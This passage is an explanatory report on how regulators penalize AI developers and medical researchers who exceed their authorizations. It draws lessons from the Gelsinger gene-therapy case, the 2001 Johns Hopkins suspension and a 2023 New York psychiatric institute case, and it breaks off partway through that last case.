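# What oversight bodies do when AI developers exceed their authorization, and which penalties prevent a repeat

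## Authorization, overreach and the remedies available afterwards

Many risky activities require permission in advance, like testing a new drug on patients or running driverless cars on California's roads. The authorization covers a specified activity and sets limits on it, such as a maximum dose or a list of streets. Overreach means acting beyond those limits, knowingly or not. The body that gave permission often learns of the overreach only afterwards, when refusing permission can no longer prevent it.

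Suppose a regulator has allowed an AI company to train a model with a set amount of training compute (the total number of calculations that go into training) and to open it to a thousand testers. Six months later, the regulator learns that the company used three times as much compute and released the model to the public. By then the company can copy the model's files, its engineers have learned from building it, and customers are using it. The regulator can order the company to withdraw the model, fine it, or only issue a warning. Which of these would deter the company, or a rival, from doing the same thing next year?

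Few AI developers have yet needed authorization, so few could have exceeded it. Most of the evidence comes from research on people, where American universities and hospitals have worked under prior approval for decades and overseers have had to deal with those that went beyond it. The comparison is rough, because a drug trial puts known patients at risk, while a model can harm people its developer has never heard of. But in both settings, overseers have set limits and found out late that someone had exceeded them.

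### Four kinds of overreach

A developer might train a model at a larger scale than it declared or than its permit allows, much as the sponsor of a drug trial might raise the dose. Under the US Food and Drug Administration's *IND Application Reporting*, guidance on trials of investigational new drugs, a sponsor should file an amendment before going beyond the protocol, the written plan that fixes who may enroll and what researchers may do to them. Any increase in an individual's dose or length of exposure can require an amendment, but an increase in the number of subjects requires one only if it is significant. A regulator limiting training compute would face a similar choice between a strict limit and one with a margin, which could determine whether a developer that exceeded the limit by two percent had broken the rule.

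A company can also exceed its authorization at deployment, by training a model within its permit and then releasing it too widely. This is like selling a drug that is still being tested. The US regulation *Investigational New Drug Application* (eCFR) forbids a sponsor to distribute an experimental drug commercially or even test market it. The sponsor needs separate written authorization from the FDA to charge trial participants for the drug. It also may not unduly prolong a trial once the results appear sufficient to support an application for approval. A similar rule for AI would cover a product that stays in "beta" for years while millions of people use it.

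A developer can also exceed its authorization by changing a system after approval, for example by retraining it or removing a safeguard. In human research, investigators must keep to the approved plan until the institutional review board (IRB), the committee that approves studies on people, has approved the change. The US Department of Health and Human Services' *Unofficial Revised Common Rule Regulatory Text* (2018) makes one exception, for changes that eliminate an apparent immediate hazard to a subject. eCFR's *IRB Functions and Operations* contains a parallel rule for trials under the FDA. The AI equivalent of the exception would be an emergency patch that the developer reports to the regulator afterwards.

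Even this well-established rule was partly unclear. In 2012 advisers to HHS noted that the department's research-protection office treated every intentional departure from a protocol as a change needing prior approval, but had never put that position in writing. Much of the regulated community did not know about it. Some overreach happens because the overseer has not published the limits it applies.

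The remaining kind is activity outside the limits of a test. A company with permission to test an AI agent in a sealed environment might connect it to live systems, or a company testing cars might send one onto a road its permit does not cover. Similarly, a researcher might enroll a patient whom the protocol excludes, or run a study that no approved protocol covers. The developer may hold a valid permit, which makes it easy to describe the episode as part of the test.

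### Permissions and duties in AI law

The main US and EU rules for frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, impose duties but do not require prior permission. The EU AI Act requires these developers to document their models and, for models it classes as posing systemic risk, to assess risks and report serious incidents. It also gives the European Commission powers to fine providers and restrict models. The Act uses training compute as a threshold for the further duties, not as a limit on what developers may train. California's frontier-AI law requires published safety frameworks and incident reports, but no permit to train or release a model. The US order that took two Anthropic models offline in June 2026 rested on export controls, not on the terms of a release permit. Driverless cars are the clear exception, because California requires a permit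 before a company tests or deploys them on public roads.

The overseer's remedies depend on whether the company exceeded a permit or broke a duty. If it exceeded a permit, the overseer can suspend the permit, and the company must then stop. If it broke a duty, such as a duty to report an accident, the overseer has to establish the breach and then seek whatever penalty the law provides. Where there was no permit and no duty applied, the company may have behaved recklessly without giving the overseer a case, unless another law covers its conduct.

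Some researchers want to move frontier AI towards licensing. In *Frontier AI Regulation*, Anderljung, Barnhart and colleagues (2023) contrasted penalizing companies after the fact with requiring a licence to deploy a model widely, and potentially to develop it. They gave two main reasons for licensing development too. Thieves may steal a model before its release, and the line between development and deployment is blurry because companies already use models internally and test them on crowdworkers. They thought only the highest-risk activities warranted licences. A licensing system would make the human-research cases more relevant, since a developer could exceed its licence just as a hospital can exceed a protocol.

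### How the United States oversees research on people

Under the Common Rule, the policy on human research that US federal agencies share, approval from an institutional review board (IRB) allows a study to proceed "within the constraints set forth by the IRB". The board must include a scientist, a non-scientist and someone with no tie to the institution, and members with a conflict of interest may not take part in a review. University officials can block a study that the IRB has approved, but they cannot approve one that it has not. The IRB can suspend or end its approval if researchers depart from its requirements or if subjects suffer unexpected serious harm. The committee that is often the first able to stop an overreach therefore usually belongs to the same institution as the researchers. That is changing for drug trials. *Institutional Review Boards* (2023), a review by GAO, Congress's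 audit office, found that independent IRBs handled 48 percent of investigational drug research in 2021, up from 25 percent in 2012.

The institution's assurance, its written promise to follow the federal rules, sits above the IRB. Without one, an institution cannot run federally funded studies on people. The Office for Human Research Protections (OHRP), a small office inside HHS, approves these assurances and can restrict them. Since one assurance covers many studies, a restriction can stop the work of researchers who did nothing wrong, which makes it more frightening and much less targeted than an IRB's power over a single study.

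Institutions must also promptly report to OHRP any unanticipated problems involving risks to people, any serious or continuing noncompliance, and any suspension or termination of IRB approval. The rules set no deadline, but OHRP (2022) suggests that "prompt" may mean days for a more serious incident and a few weeks for a lesser one. The office generally first reviews a report within two business days, considers whether the institution's corrective actions are adequate, and keeps requesting information until it is satisfied. Complaints, which can be anonymous, are its other main source of information about problems. When OHRP opens an investigation, it usually begins by asking the institution to investigate itself.

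OHRP covers research that HHS conducts or funds, along with any other research that an institution has voluntarily placed under its assurance. The FDA covers trials of drugs, devices and other products that it regulates, whoever pays for them. When HHS funds a trial of such a product, both agencies have jurisdiction and they confer. OHRP can restrict an institution's access to federal research money, while the FDA controls access to experimental products and to the market. Research that involves neither federal money nor an FDA-regulated product can fall outside both agencies' jurisdiction, as often happens when a technology company uses its own funds to experiment on its users.

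### The remedies, from weakest to strongest

The usual remedies form a rough ladder. The table shows who can use each of them in American human research.

| Remedy | Effect | Who can use it |
|---|---|---|
| Finding | States that an institution broke the rules | OHRP, in a published determination letter; the FDA, in a letter after an inspection |
| Corrective action | Makes the institution change its procedures | OHRP and the FDA |
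| Restriction | Attaches conditions, or stops new studies or new enrollment | OHRP, through the assurance; the FDA, through the IRB |
| Suspension | Stops some or all work until the institution meets conditions | An IRB, for a study it approved; OHRP, for as much as all HHS-funded human research at an institution |
| Fine | Takes money | Not among OHRP's remedies; the FDA can seek fines for certain breaches, such as late reporting of trial results |
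| Individual exclusion | Bars a person from experimental products or from federal funding | The FDA, by disqualification; HHS officials, by debarment |
| Prosecution | Can end in a criminal conviction | The Justice Department |

The order is only approximate. For a large research university, a week without any human studies could easily hurt more than a fine.

Under the 2024 procedures that HHS publishes for OHRP, the office can require corrective action and restrict an assurance, but it can only recommend to other officials that someone be removed from a project or debarred from funding across the federal government. Most of the procedure concerns the less severe measures. OHRP closes an investigation once it decides that the corrective action plan adequately addresses what it found.

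The FDA has more remedies. Under eCFR's *Administrative Actions for Noncompliance*, it can write to an IRB or its parent institution, demand a corrective plan, reinspect, and in the meantime require the IRB to withhold approval of new studies or keep new subjects out of existing ones. It can disqualify the IRB or institution only if they refuse or repeatedly fail to comply, and the noncompliance adversely affects subjects' rights or welfare. It can disqualify individual investigators for repeatedly or deliberately violating the rules or submitting false reports. FDA's *Clinical Investigator Administrative Actions* (2022) describes a long process: a notice, a chance to explain, usually the offer of a hearing, then the commissioner's decision. An investigator can end the process early by signing an agreement to accept disqualification or lesser restrictions. The FDA posts these investigators'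 names online, and a disqualified investigator can later apply for reinstatement.

Stopping work can itself hurt people. A patient halfway through an experimental treatment may be worse off if it ends, so OHRP can let enrolled subjects continue during a suspension when that is in their best interests. The FDA can likewise let a patient keep receiving a product if withdrawing it could threaten the patient's life. An AI regulator would face a milder version of this problem if a hospital depended on a model that the regulator wanted withdrawn.

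The closest medical parallel to a model that a company should not have trained is probably data from a disqualified investigator. After a disqualification, the FDA re-examines sponsors' applications that contain that person's data. It excludes the unreliable data and determines whether the rest still supports the study or the product. If it does not, the agency can end the study or withdraw the product's approval. With a trained model, nobody can simply remove the excess training and evaluate what remains. At best, the regulator could make the developer return to a copy saved before training passed the limit, if the developer had kept one.

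### When a penalty deters

The simplest model of deterrence compares two amounts. Let *G* be what a party gains by overreaching, *F* the size of the penalty, and *p* the chance that the overseer both discovers the overreach and punishes it. The expected penalty is *p* × *F*, and a party that cares only about money stays within its limits if

*p* × *F* > *G*.

Suppose a developer stands to gain $200 million by tripling a training run beyond its permit. The regulator has a 25 percent chance of finding out and, if it does, a 40 percent chance of enforcing a penalty, so the probability of punishment, *p*, is 0.25 × 0.40, or 0.10. If the fine is $500 million, the expected penalty is $50 million, and the developer comes out $150 million ahead on average. To make the violation unprofitable on average, the regulator would have to raise the fine above $2 billion or, if it kept the fine at $500 million,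 catch and punish more than 40 percent of such cases.

Now suppose the regulator also makes the developer destroy the model before it has earned anything. The developer still keeps its $200 million nine times out of ten, so the fine needed to deter it falls only from $2 billion to $1.8 billion. With *p* at 0.5, the same order would halve the necessary fine, from $400 million to $200 million. Taking away the product of an overreach is therefore a strong deterrent mainly when the overseer is already good at catching violations.

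In human research, routine inspection adds very little to *p*. GAO counted about 2,300 IRBs in the United States, and OHRP aimed to make three or four routine inspections a year. At that rate, inspecting every IRB once would take more than 500 years. The FDA averaged 133 inspections a year between fiscal years 2010 and 2021. It later calculated that inspecting every IRB once in five years would take more than 300 a year, about three times the number it was then conducting. Complaints and incident reports catch problems that inspections miss, but OHRP opened far fewer investigations in the early 2010s than in 2000.

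If an overseer learns of most overreach from the institutions themselves, a harsher penalty gives them a reason to keep quiet, so *p* may fall as *F* rises. The formula treats the two as independent. It also assumes that people weigh the gain from overreach against the expected penalty. A researcher who misread a protocol did no such weighing, and better training may do more for that person than a fine would. The penalty may also fall on someone other than the person who gained, as when an investigator gets a publication and the university loses its funding.

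A penalty can also change the behavior of people who never receive it. The purposes of enforcement that Anderljung and colleagues list include specific deterrence of the offender and general deterrence of everyone else. General deterrence depends on publicity. The HHS Office of Inspector General's *OHRP Generally Conducted Its Compliance Activities Independently* (2017) describes a surgeon who performed experimental orthopedic operations without IRB approval. The institution made the surgeon take more training and withdraw a publication on the research. OHRP accepted this without opening an evaluation or issuing a determination letter. The institution's measures may have deterred this surgeon, but surgeons elsewhere had no letter from OHRP to learn from.

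### What to ask of each case

Judging whether a remedy worked starts with identifying what the party exceeded and whether it was a permission, a duty or neither. The next step is to establish how the overseer found out, because a confession, a complaint and a newspaper story imply very different chances of catching the next offender. Then comes what the overseer imposed and how fast, since a suspension has no effect if it comes after the last patient has gone home. The burden may also have fallen on someone other than the offender, such as patients or uninvolved colleagues.

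Two further questions are whether anyone checked that the promised changes were made and whether the overreach recurred. The Office for Human Research Protections can check through follow-up evaluations, but closing a case does not guarantee that it will. Without a check, having no second offense on record may mean only that nobody looked. The answer on recurrence can therefore be "yes", "no, and somebody checked", or "unknown", and unknowns should not count as successes.

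## The University of Pennsylvania gene-therapy trial: a protocol exceeded and a patient killed

Jesse Gelsinger died on September 17, 1999, at 18, four days after doctors at the University of Pennsylvania (Penn) infused a modified cold virus into the artery that feeds the liver. He had a mild form of ornithine transcarbamylase (OTC) deficiency, an inherited disorder in which the liver fails to clear ammonia from the blood. Diet and drugs mostly controlled it. The virus carried a working copy of his defective gene, but nobody expected it to treat him. The trial was a safety study in which each successive group of volunteers received a higher dose. His father said he joined to help other people.

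Gelsinger's death was the first directly attributed to gene transfer, according to *The Gelsinger Case* (Steinbrook, 2008). The FDA, an advisory committee at the National Institutes of Health (NIH) and the IRBs of two Philadelphia hospitals had all approved the trial. James Wilson, who directed Penn's Institute for Human Gene Therapy, was the trial's sponsor and had signed an FDA form promising to follow the protocol. The surgeon Steven Raper ran the study at Penn's hospital. Mark Batshaw, of Children's National Medical Center in Washington, was the expert on the disease.

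### The limits and what the researchers did

The FDA set out its charges in two letters to Wilson, the *Notice of Initiation of Disqualification Proceeding and Opportunity to Explain* (2000) and the *Notice of Opportunity for Hearing* (2002). Several of the charges concern Gelsinger's eligibility. The protocol admitted only people whose plasma ammonia was below 70 micromoles per liter, but his was 114 three days before the infusion and 91 the day before.

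Penn replied that the patient had enrolled properly in June and that the investigators had judged the later rise in his ammonia to be temporary, according to The Pennsylvania Gazette's *Clinical Trials Put on Hold at Gene-Therapy Lab*. It added that the ammonia had not killed him, though the FDA had never alleged that it had. The autopsy and later tests pointed to a massive immune reaction to the virus. In *Lessons learned from the gene therapy trial for ornithine transcarbamylase deficiency*, Wilson (2009) explained that ammonia fluctuates a lot in this disorder and that the team had never specified when it had to be below 70. He conceded that the protocol left no room for the clinicians' judgment that the fluctuation did not matter. The first version of the protocol, however, had set a stricter limit of 50 that applied "at the time of the study". When the team raised the limit in 1997,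 the new figure appeared on page 19 of the revised protocol but not in the list of changes at the front.

Gelsinger was also the second person treated in his dose group. Men with the disorder can be more fragile than women, and the FDA maintained that it had agreed with Wilson by telephone in 1996 that a man could only be treated third. Penn called the rule ambiguous. According to The Daily Pennsylvanian's *Penn denies major lapses in gene study* (2000), Penn cited an FDA document that only ruled out treating a man first. But the FDA could quote Wilson's own memo from the week of the call, which recorded its request that the man "always" be the third patient. Setting a limit by telephone invites this kind of dispute, although the memo makes Penn's reading hard to accept.

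The most important charge concerns the stopping rule. The protocol required the study to halt if even one patient had a significant reaction, defined as Grade III or higher. In 2000 the FDA listed five patients whose Grade III reactions had no other explanation and might have come from the virus. By 2002 it was pressing this charge over two of them, both with raised liver enzymes. A halt might have kept the trial from reaching Gelsinger's dose.

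The FDA also looks worst on this charge. It acknowledged that after some earlier Grade III reactions it had let the researchers enroll another patient each time. The researchers had passed a point where they were supposed to stop, and Penn admitted that it had sent full reports on two patients several months late and should have talked to the FDA before continuing. But the FDA had had those reports for more than six months when, in August 1999, it approved the move to the sixth and highest dose, which killed Gelsinger.

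A 1998 violation involving a different patient is harder to excuse because the researchers had asked for permission and been refused. The protocol excluded anyone whose antibodies against the virus measured 1,280 or more. Wilson's institute asked the FDA to drop the rule, and on February 23 the FDA refused. About two weeks later, the team infused a patient who measured exactly 1,280, the lowest level the rule excluded.

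The consent form omitted safety information. In 1996 the FDA asked Wilson to tell volunteers not to donate blood, eggs or sperm. He confirmed in writing that he had added the instruction, but it never appeared in the form. The team also left out the liver reactions in earlier volunteers and a dangerous clotting disorder in monkeys that had received higher doses. Three weeks after one of those monkeys was given the virus, the team infused another volunteer without updating the form. Wilson later acknowledged to the FDA that he should have amended it.

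The researchers exceeded their permission when they enrolled ineligible people, continued past the stopping point and changed the entry criteria without approval. They also failed in their duties to update the consent form and to inform the IRBs accurately, which helped to hide the overreach.

### Why the overseers found out so late

Penn's IRB could have stopped the trial, but it relied on the researchers' annual reports. In August 1997 Wilson reported zero adverse effects, although each of the first three volunteers had experienced mild or moderate ones. In August 1999, a month before Gelsinger's infusion, he wrote that "all participants have remained well". According to the FDA, six of them had experienced Grade III reactions since the previous report.

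The board also had little capacity to catch this. Penn's IRBs were handling three to four thousand protocols a year, according to the University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *Report of Independent Panel Reviewing the University of Pennsylvania's Institute* (2000). Wilson counted four boards with a total staff of five. Drug companies sponsored most trials at Penn and had to provide professional monitoring. Wilson sponsored this one, and his institute monitored itself, with at most seven quality-assurance staff for up to seven sets of trials. He later wrote that they should not have gone ahead without enough people.

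Reporting was poor outside Penn. A Senate hearing in February 2000 revealed that, of 691 reports of serious adverse events in gene-therapy experiments, researchers had filed only 39 with the NIH on time. But *Eight Years after Jesse's Death, Are Human Research Subjects Any Safer?* (Gelsinger and Shamoo, 2008) puts the share of such reactions that had reached the FDA at 95 percent. Paul Gelsinger, who co-wrote the paper, is Jesse's father. So the FDA already had much of the information and had not passed it on.

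The researchers reported Gelsinger's death promptly. The Washington Post ran the story on September 29, and FDA inspectors examined the institute's records on various days between November 30 and January 19. Seventeen people had gone through the trial before Gelsinger, with repeated breaches, and nobody had stopped it. If he had recovered as they did, the inspectors might never have come. A researcher who exceeds a protocol but whose patients happen to recover may therefore face almost no chance of a penalty, however large the official penalty is.

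### From the hold to the disqualification case

The institute halted the trial as soon as Gelsinger died. Four months later, on January 21, 2000, the FDA (2000) put on hold all eight of the institute's applications to test new treatments, because the same oversight failures might affect the other studies. To lift the hold, the institute had to produce a monitoring plan and either certify that each study had followed its protocol or report every deficiency. Research continued in the rest of Penn, which had more than 3,900 protocols under way. At some other universities, regulators have suspended research across the whole institution.

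Penn at first wanted to reopen the gene-therapy program, according to Steinbrook. On May 24, after the outside panel had reported, it announced instead that the institute would stop sponsoring clinical trials and do only laboratory and animal work (University of Pennsylvania, 2000). Wilson remained director, and the institute's $25 million budget shrank by about a fifth, as California Healthline's *UPenn Institute Halts Research on Humans* reported. The institute had already given up human research when the FDA sent another warning letter in July, this time about the animal studies behind the trials.

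Wilson and Penn both had a financial interest in Genovo, a company that Wilson had helped found and that had rights to his gene-transfer discoveries. He and his family held a 30 percent nonvoting stake, and Penn held 3.2 percent. In August 2000 another company agreed to buy Genovo for stock. Wilson's share was then worth about $13.5 million and Penn's about $1.4 million, though the stock price later plummeted. Steinbrook found no evidence that these interests had anything to do with the death, but neither Wilson nor Penn could prove that the interests had played no part.

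The Gelsinger family sued in September 2000 and settled in November for an undisclosed sum. The legal scholar Robin Fretwell Wilson writes in *Estate of Gelsinger v. Trustees of University of Pennsylvania* (2009) that no public court record of the dispute exists.

On November 30, 2000, the FDA moved to disqualify James Wilson from receiving experimental drugs. Raper and Batshaw got warning letters. *FDA seeks to disqualify Penn researcher* (The Daily Pennsylvanian, 2000) quoted a bioethicist who called disqualification a "death penalty, of sorts, for researchers". Wilson answered in writing in March 2001. OHRP accepted Penn's corrective actions that September. In February 2002 the FDA rejected Wilson's explanations, offered him a hearing and repeated its offer to settle. Wilson announced in April 2002 that he would step down as director, and the institute closed that summer. Three years later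 the FDA still had not decided his case.

### The 2005 settlement

On February 9, 2005, the Justice Department announced civil settlements with both institutions and all three researchers. Penn agreed to pay $517,496 and Children's National Medical Center $514,622. The announcement, which appears in full in the University of Pennsylvania Almanac's *U.S. Settles Case of Gene Therapy Study That Ended With Teen’s Death* (2005), lists no payment by the researchers. They accepted limits on their work instead. Wilson's were the most severe, because he had been the sponsor:

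- He could not sponsor any FDA-regulated trial for five years.
- After training, he could do restricted clinical work for three years, on one study at a time, under a government-approved medical monitor, an outside research company or both.
- A special monitor would follow any of his animal research that could affect the safety of people in a trial, and report to the NIH and the FDA twice a year.
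- If he did not complete the training and the supervised period, the restrictions would continue beyond the five years.
- He had to lecture and write an article on the lessons of the trial, and to advocate including a statement from the Gelsinger family if they wanted one.

Raper and Batshaw accepted training and three years of supervised clinical work.

None of the five admitted the allegations, and all maintained that their conduct had been lawful and appropriate. The settlement also ended the FDA's proceeding, so the agency never ruled on whether Wilson had violated its rules repeatedly or deliberately. The Justice Department had relied on the False Claims Act, a law against defrauding the government, and alleged false statements in grant applications, progress reports and submissions to the FDA and the IRBs. The payments resolved those allegations without establishing that anyone had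 caused Gelsinger's death.

The restrictions were odd for a research leader because they limited Wilson's clinical work but barely affected his laboratory, where he said the settlement let him continue "fully and without restriction." He had not worked with human subjects since January 2000. Under the settlement, he could return to clinical work under supervision once trained, but he could not sponsor a trial or work without restriction before February 2010. By settling instead of disqualifying him, the government gained continuing supervision and a public article but gave up a finding against him.

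### What Wilson and Penn did next

Wilson's 2009 article went further than the settlement. He wrote that a number of the government's allegations had merit, called the noncompliance "inexcusable" and accepted full responsibility, but maintained that the team had never meant to mislead anyone. He described a protocol as a contract that researchers must follow literally. He also argued that people with a financial stake in a trial should not run it, though they might help design it.

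Meanwhile he had returned to the laboratory, at times with only one doctoral student, because the scandal had put off recruits. There he identified viruses that helped revive gene therapy, including one that Novartis used in an approved treatment for spinal muscular atrophy. By 2022 his new program at Penn had about 300 staff and had brought the university around $440 million, according to an investigation by the news site STAT published in The Philadelphia Inquirer, *Penn scientist, towering figure in the gene therapy world, presided over toxic, abusive workplace* (2022). He had ownership stakes, research agreements or consulting arrangements with more than a dozen companies, all properly disclosed.

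There is no record of Wilson breaching a trial protocol again. That is weaker evidence of deterrence than it sounds, because he spent five years away from human research and the next five under limits on it, and companies have since taken many of his discoveries into patients. Monitors were supposed to check on him during the settlement period, but his compliance after it ended is largely unknown. STAT's main allegations concerned bullying, but former employees also described poor documentation. Two of them said that in 2019 staff could not find records of where the cells used in nearly every project had come from, including those for three drugs intended for human testing. The FDA's demands in 2000 had included accurate records. These are allegations about a laboratory, not findings about a trial, but they are a reason not to assume that every old habit had gone.

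Penn changed its research oversight considerably. By 2008 it had eight IRBs with a staff of 23, mandatory training for investigators and a 14-person office overseeing research on people. Since 2003 its policy has barred researchers with significant financial interests in a trial from taking part in it, except in compelling circumstances.

### The death, the publicity and the penalties

The order of events suggests that the death and the publicity did more than the penalties to bring about Penn's reforms. Within nine months of the death, Penn set up its reviews, brought in outside monitors and withdrew the institute from human trials. It paid the government almost five years after that. Penn had already made most of its reforms listed in the Justice Department's announcement. Its payment was about a quarter of one percent of the $213 million that its human research had received in fiscal 1999,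 so the prospect of paying it is unlikely to have driven the reforms.

Researchers elsewhere also changed their behavior, though they weren't punished. After Gelsinger died, the NIH and the FDA reminded gene-therapy researchers of their duty to report adverse events. The NIH soon received nearly 700 reports, some about earlier deaths. A reminder during a scandal was enough to prompt these reports, though fear of being punished like Penn may have helped.

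The FDA's hold is the exception. Penn first wanted to reopen the program, but the hold prevented that until the FDA was satisfied. The outside panel told Penn that the FDA's actions made substantial changes unavoidable. The hold also took effect within months and stopped the activity in which the overreach had occurred, which neither the disqualification case nor the settlement could do. Publicity and enforcement partly overlapped, since some of the most damaging news stories were about what the FDA's inspectors had found. A few of Penn's reforms grew out of an earlier outside review of its IRB system, which finished in the summer of 1999.

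Steinbrook thought there was no way to know for sure whether research subjects became safer. Gelsinger and Shamoo thought they had not, and noted that the FDA was inspecting only about 1 percent of trial sites. They put more weight on detecting danger early. The NIH and the FDA eventually built a shared system for reporting adverse reactions to gene therapy, which the FDA had failed to create in the 1990s. An FDA representative told Paul Gelsinger that his son Jesse would still be alive if the system had existed before he entered the trial.

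## Shutting down a whole institution: Johns Hopkins in 2001 and the New York State Psychiatric Institute in 2023

At Penn, the FDA stopped one institute's trials and let the rest of the university's research continue. OHRP can stop all of an institution's federally funded research on people at once by suspending its assurance. Its predecessor suspended the assurance of Duke University Medical Center in May 1999 because of failings in how the center's IRB worked, and restored it four days later.

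OHRP used the same power against Johns Hopkins in 2001 and the New York State Psychiatric Institute in 2023. Hopkins got its assurance back in three days, while the Psychiatric Institute waited more than 18 months. Both cases began with the death of a volunteer in a single study, and in both, investigators then found problems across the institution.

### A healthy volunteer in Baltimore

Ellen Roche was 24 and healthy when she volunteered for an asthma-related study of how deep breaths relax the airways. Researchers at the Johns Hopkins Bayview Medical Center had her inhale hexamethonium, a drug that blocks certain nerve signals. She was the third person in the study to inhale it. Her lungs failed, and she died on June 2, 2001.

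The researchers had changed the experiment without asking the IRB, according to OHRP's letter of July 19, 2001. They had told the IRB that they would dissolve the drug in saline, but used distilled water from the first volunteer onward and added sodium bicarbonate from the second. They skipped a laboratory test that the protocol required on each solution, and they changed the aerosol equipment partway through. They also violated a reporting requirement. The first volunteer had a cough and shortness of breath for eight days, and the team gave the drug to another volunteer before those symptoms cleared and before telling the IRB about them.

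These departures may not have killed Roche. Hopkins's inquiry concluded that she most likely died from taking part in the hexamethonium phase of the experiment, which the IRB had approved. Neither the IRB nor the researchers had found the published reports linking the drug to lung damage, although a routine database search would have found them. The FDA had never approved hexamethonium for inhalation, and the supplier had labeled it for laboratory use only, but the consent form called it a "medication". Even if the team had followed the protocol exactly, Roche would have inhaled a drug that, as Hopkins conceded, the IRB had too little evidence to consider safe. OHRP therefore had to deal with both the researchers, who had exceeded their permission, and the IRB, which should not have given it.

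### What OHRP found in the IRBs

Five OHRP staff, three outside experts and an FDA representative spent July 16 to 18 at Hopkins. They read the files of more than 60 protocols and listened to recordings of two IRB meetings. Under the federal rules, an IRB must meet to review a study unless it qualifies for expedited review, a quicker procedure for low-risk studies and minor changes. The Hopkins boards approved most studies without presenting or discussing them individually at any meeting, because a subcommittee had already looked at them. The medical school's IRBs had no minutes for 18 of their last 21 meetings. OHRP praised the members' dedication but thought two boards were too few for the amount of research the school did.

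OHRP had already warned Hopkins in October 2000 that yearly reviews of ongoing studies must be "substantive and meaningful". Hopkins replied that December with a description of its procedures, and had still not received an answer when OHRP arrived at Hopkins in July 2001.

On July 19, 2001, the day after the visit, OHRP suspended the assurance. The order covered seven institutions, including the medical and nursing schools, two hospitals and the Applied Physics Laboratory. All their federally supported research on people had to stop, and they could enroll new participants only in extraordinary cases that OHRP approved in advance. Patients already in a study could continue if that was in their individual best interests.

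Hopkins called the order unwarranted. It told OHRP that its subcommittees picked out the relevant issues before each meeting, and that one member of the visiting team had seemed to favor the arrangement. OHRP answered that it did not object to subcommittees as such, but the team had unanimously found that Hopkins used them to preempt review by the full boards.

OHRP had the better argument. All the IRBs used the same shortcut, so OHRP could not tell which approvals were sound, and stopping only the asthma study would have left hundreds of doubtful ones running. Hopkins had a stronger case on timing. OHRP had held the December report for more than six months and acted only after someone died. It acknowledged that the report had appeared to show deficiencies in the re-examination of ongoing studies, though not the skipped initial reviews.

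### Three days of suspension and 13 months of supervision

OHRP restored the assurance with immediate effect in a letter of July 22, 2001, three days after the suspension order. Accounts differ on when the suspension ended, perhaps because many studies stayed closed for longer. Low-risk studies could restart at once if an IRB had approved them properly. Any other study could restart only if a full IRB had reviewed it within the past year and the minutes recorded an individual discussion and a vote. With so many minutes missing, a large share of the research must have failed that test, and those studies had to go back to an IRB one at a time.

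Hopkins submitted a corrective action plan on the second day of the suspension, and OHRP accepted it on the third, before Hopkins could have carried out much of it. The suspension got Hopkins to commit to changes quickly, and OHRP then used restrictions on the restored assurance to make sure Hopkins carried them out. One restriction required monthly progress reports with the minutes of every IRB meeting attached.

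The boards began re-reviewing studies on July 21. Their minutes showed what went wrong in the rush, and OHRP listed the problems in a letter of October 3, 2001. One investigator told the board "you don't have the whole protocol", and the board approved the study anyway. At the same meeting, a member thought a consent form was inaccurate but "not worth holding up the study to fix". Another board approved cancer trials with no oncologist present, after its chair had said they wished one were there. In one case, an investigator who did not belong to the IRB added a protocol to the end of the agenda, and the board approved it even though the investigator seems to have been the only person who had read the documents.

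This is a weakness of having an internal committee approve the return of studies one by one. Every approval put a colleague back to work, so the members were under pressure to approve quickly, and they were the same people whose habits had led to the suspension. The Bayview IRB, which had approved the hexamethonium study, did better, and OHRP commended the quality of its reviews, but one of its primary reviewers admitted to not having read an updated protocol.

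OHRP caught these lapses because Hopkins was sending it near-verbatim transcripts as minutes. In the same letter, it suggested that Hopkins consider an alternative to transcripts. It demanded a response on each point and kept the restrictions in place, but let Hopkins switch to quarterly reports.

Three OHRP staff returned to Johns Hopkins on June 6, 2002. By then the medical school had four IRBs instead of two, with more support staff, new meeting procedures and a new vice dean for clinical research. In a letter of August 23, 2002, OHRP called the system "markedly enhanced" and lifted the restriction, 13 months after the suspension. The office had reviewed a year of reports and visited the school, which is more checking than it does in most cases.

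OHRP confirmed during the visit that Hopkins had made the promised changes. Because it examined the IRBs and not the conduct of individual studies, it could not determine whether researchers kept to their protocols afterwards. OHRP also ended the progress reports and said it saw no need for further involvement. By the standard set out earlier, the reforms count as checked, but whether overreach recurred is unknown.

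The Hopkins case also casts some doubt on general deterrence. Duke's shutdown had alarmed research universities across the country, and OHRP had written to Hopkins directly, yet two years after the shutdown Hopkins's IRBs were still approving most studies without discussing them. Other universities may well have reformed after Duke, and an overseer would never hear about any deaths those reforms prevented.

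### The cancer-drug trials in India

Two months before it lifted the restriction, OHRP sent Hopkins another severe letter. The biologist Ru Chih Huang had taken part in a study at a cancer center in India, where patients with oral cancer received injections of two experimental drugs. No Hopkins IRB had approved the study. The consent forms mentioned only the general risks of an injection and omitted the fact that nobody had given these drugs to people before. Because the letter came so soon after the suspension, the study looks like a relapse.

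Huang's trials took place in 1999 and 2000, according to OHRP's letter of June 18, 2002. They came to light later, but they preceded both Roche's death and the suspension. Huang also worked in the School of Arts and Sciences, which had its own assurance and IRB. The case therefore doesn't show whether the suspension of the medical institutions worked.

Senior Johns Hopkins officials learned of the trials at a meeting on March 23, 2001. Huang saw her role as carrying a drug to India and did not see why she needed approval, though her agreement with the cancer center named her as principal investigator. The officials recognized that the university should open an inquiry, but its general counsel advised waiting until they had made sure Huang's next trial would follow the rules. On July 14, the Times of India reported allegations about the research. The university wrote to OHRP on July 27, mentioning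 only "the possibility" that one of its scientists had been involved in a foreign study.

Hopkins later explained that it had not told OHRP about the trials because it had seen no sign of federal money in them. But in its assurance, Hopkins had promised to apply the federal rules to research on people, whoever paid for it. OHRP found that Huang had done the research without the required approval and that senior officials had not reported it promptly, as required. It did not suspend anything, but it required a new corrective action plan and made the university put someone more senior in place of the vice provost who had signed the assurance.

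The university's officials had therefore known about an overreach for almost four months when OHRP's team came to Hopkins, but a newspaper 8,000 miles away was the first to expose it. Their failure to report it is a worse sign than the overreach for an overseer that relies on institutions to report themselves.

### The suicide in New York

The New York State Psychiatric Institute is a state research center that shares buildings and staff with Columbia University. Bret Rutherford, a psychiatrist there, was testing whether levodopa, a drug for Parkinson's disease, could help older adults with depression whose thinking or walking had slowed. He hoped to recruit 90 people. He enrolled 51, KTVZ reported, and 31 of them received the drug or a placebo.

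The IRB-approved protocol excluded people who were taking medication for depression. One participant was taking both an antidepressant and a mood stabilizer when signing the consent form. According to OHRP's letter of June 23, 2023, the researchers tapered this person off antidepressants and then waited three weeks for the medication to leave the body. Neither step was in the approved protocol, and the consent form did not warn of the risks of withdrawal. The participant then started on the placebo and later died by suicide. The IRB was notified of the death on July 26, 2021.

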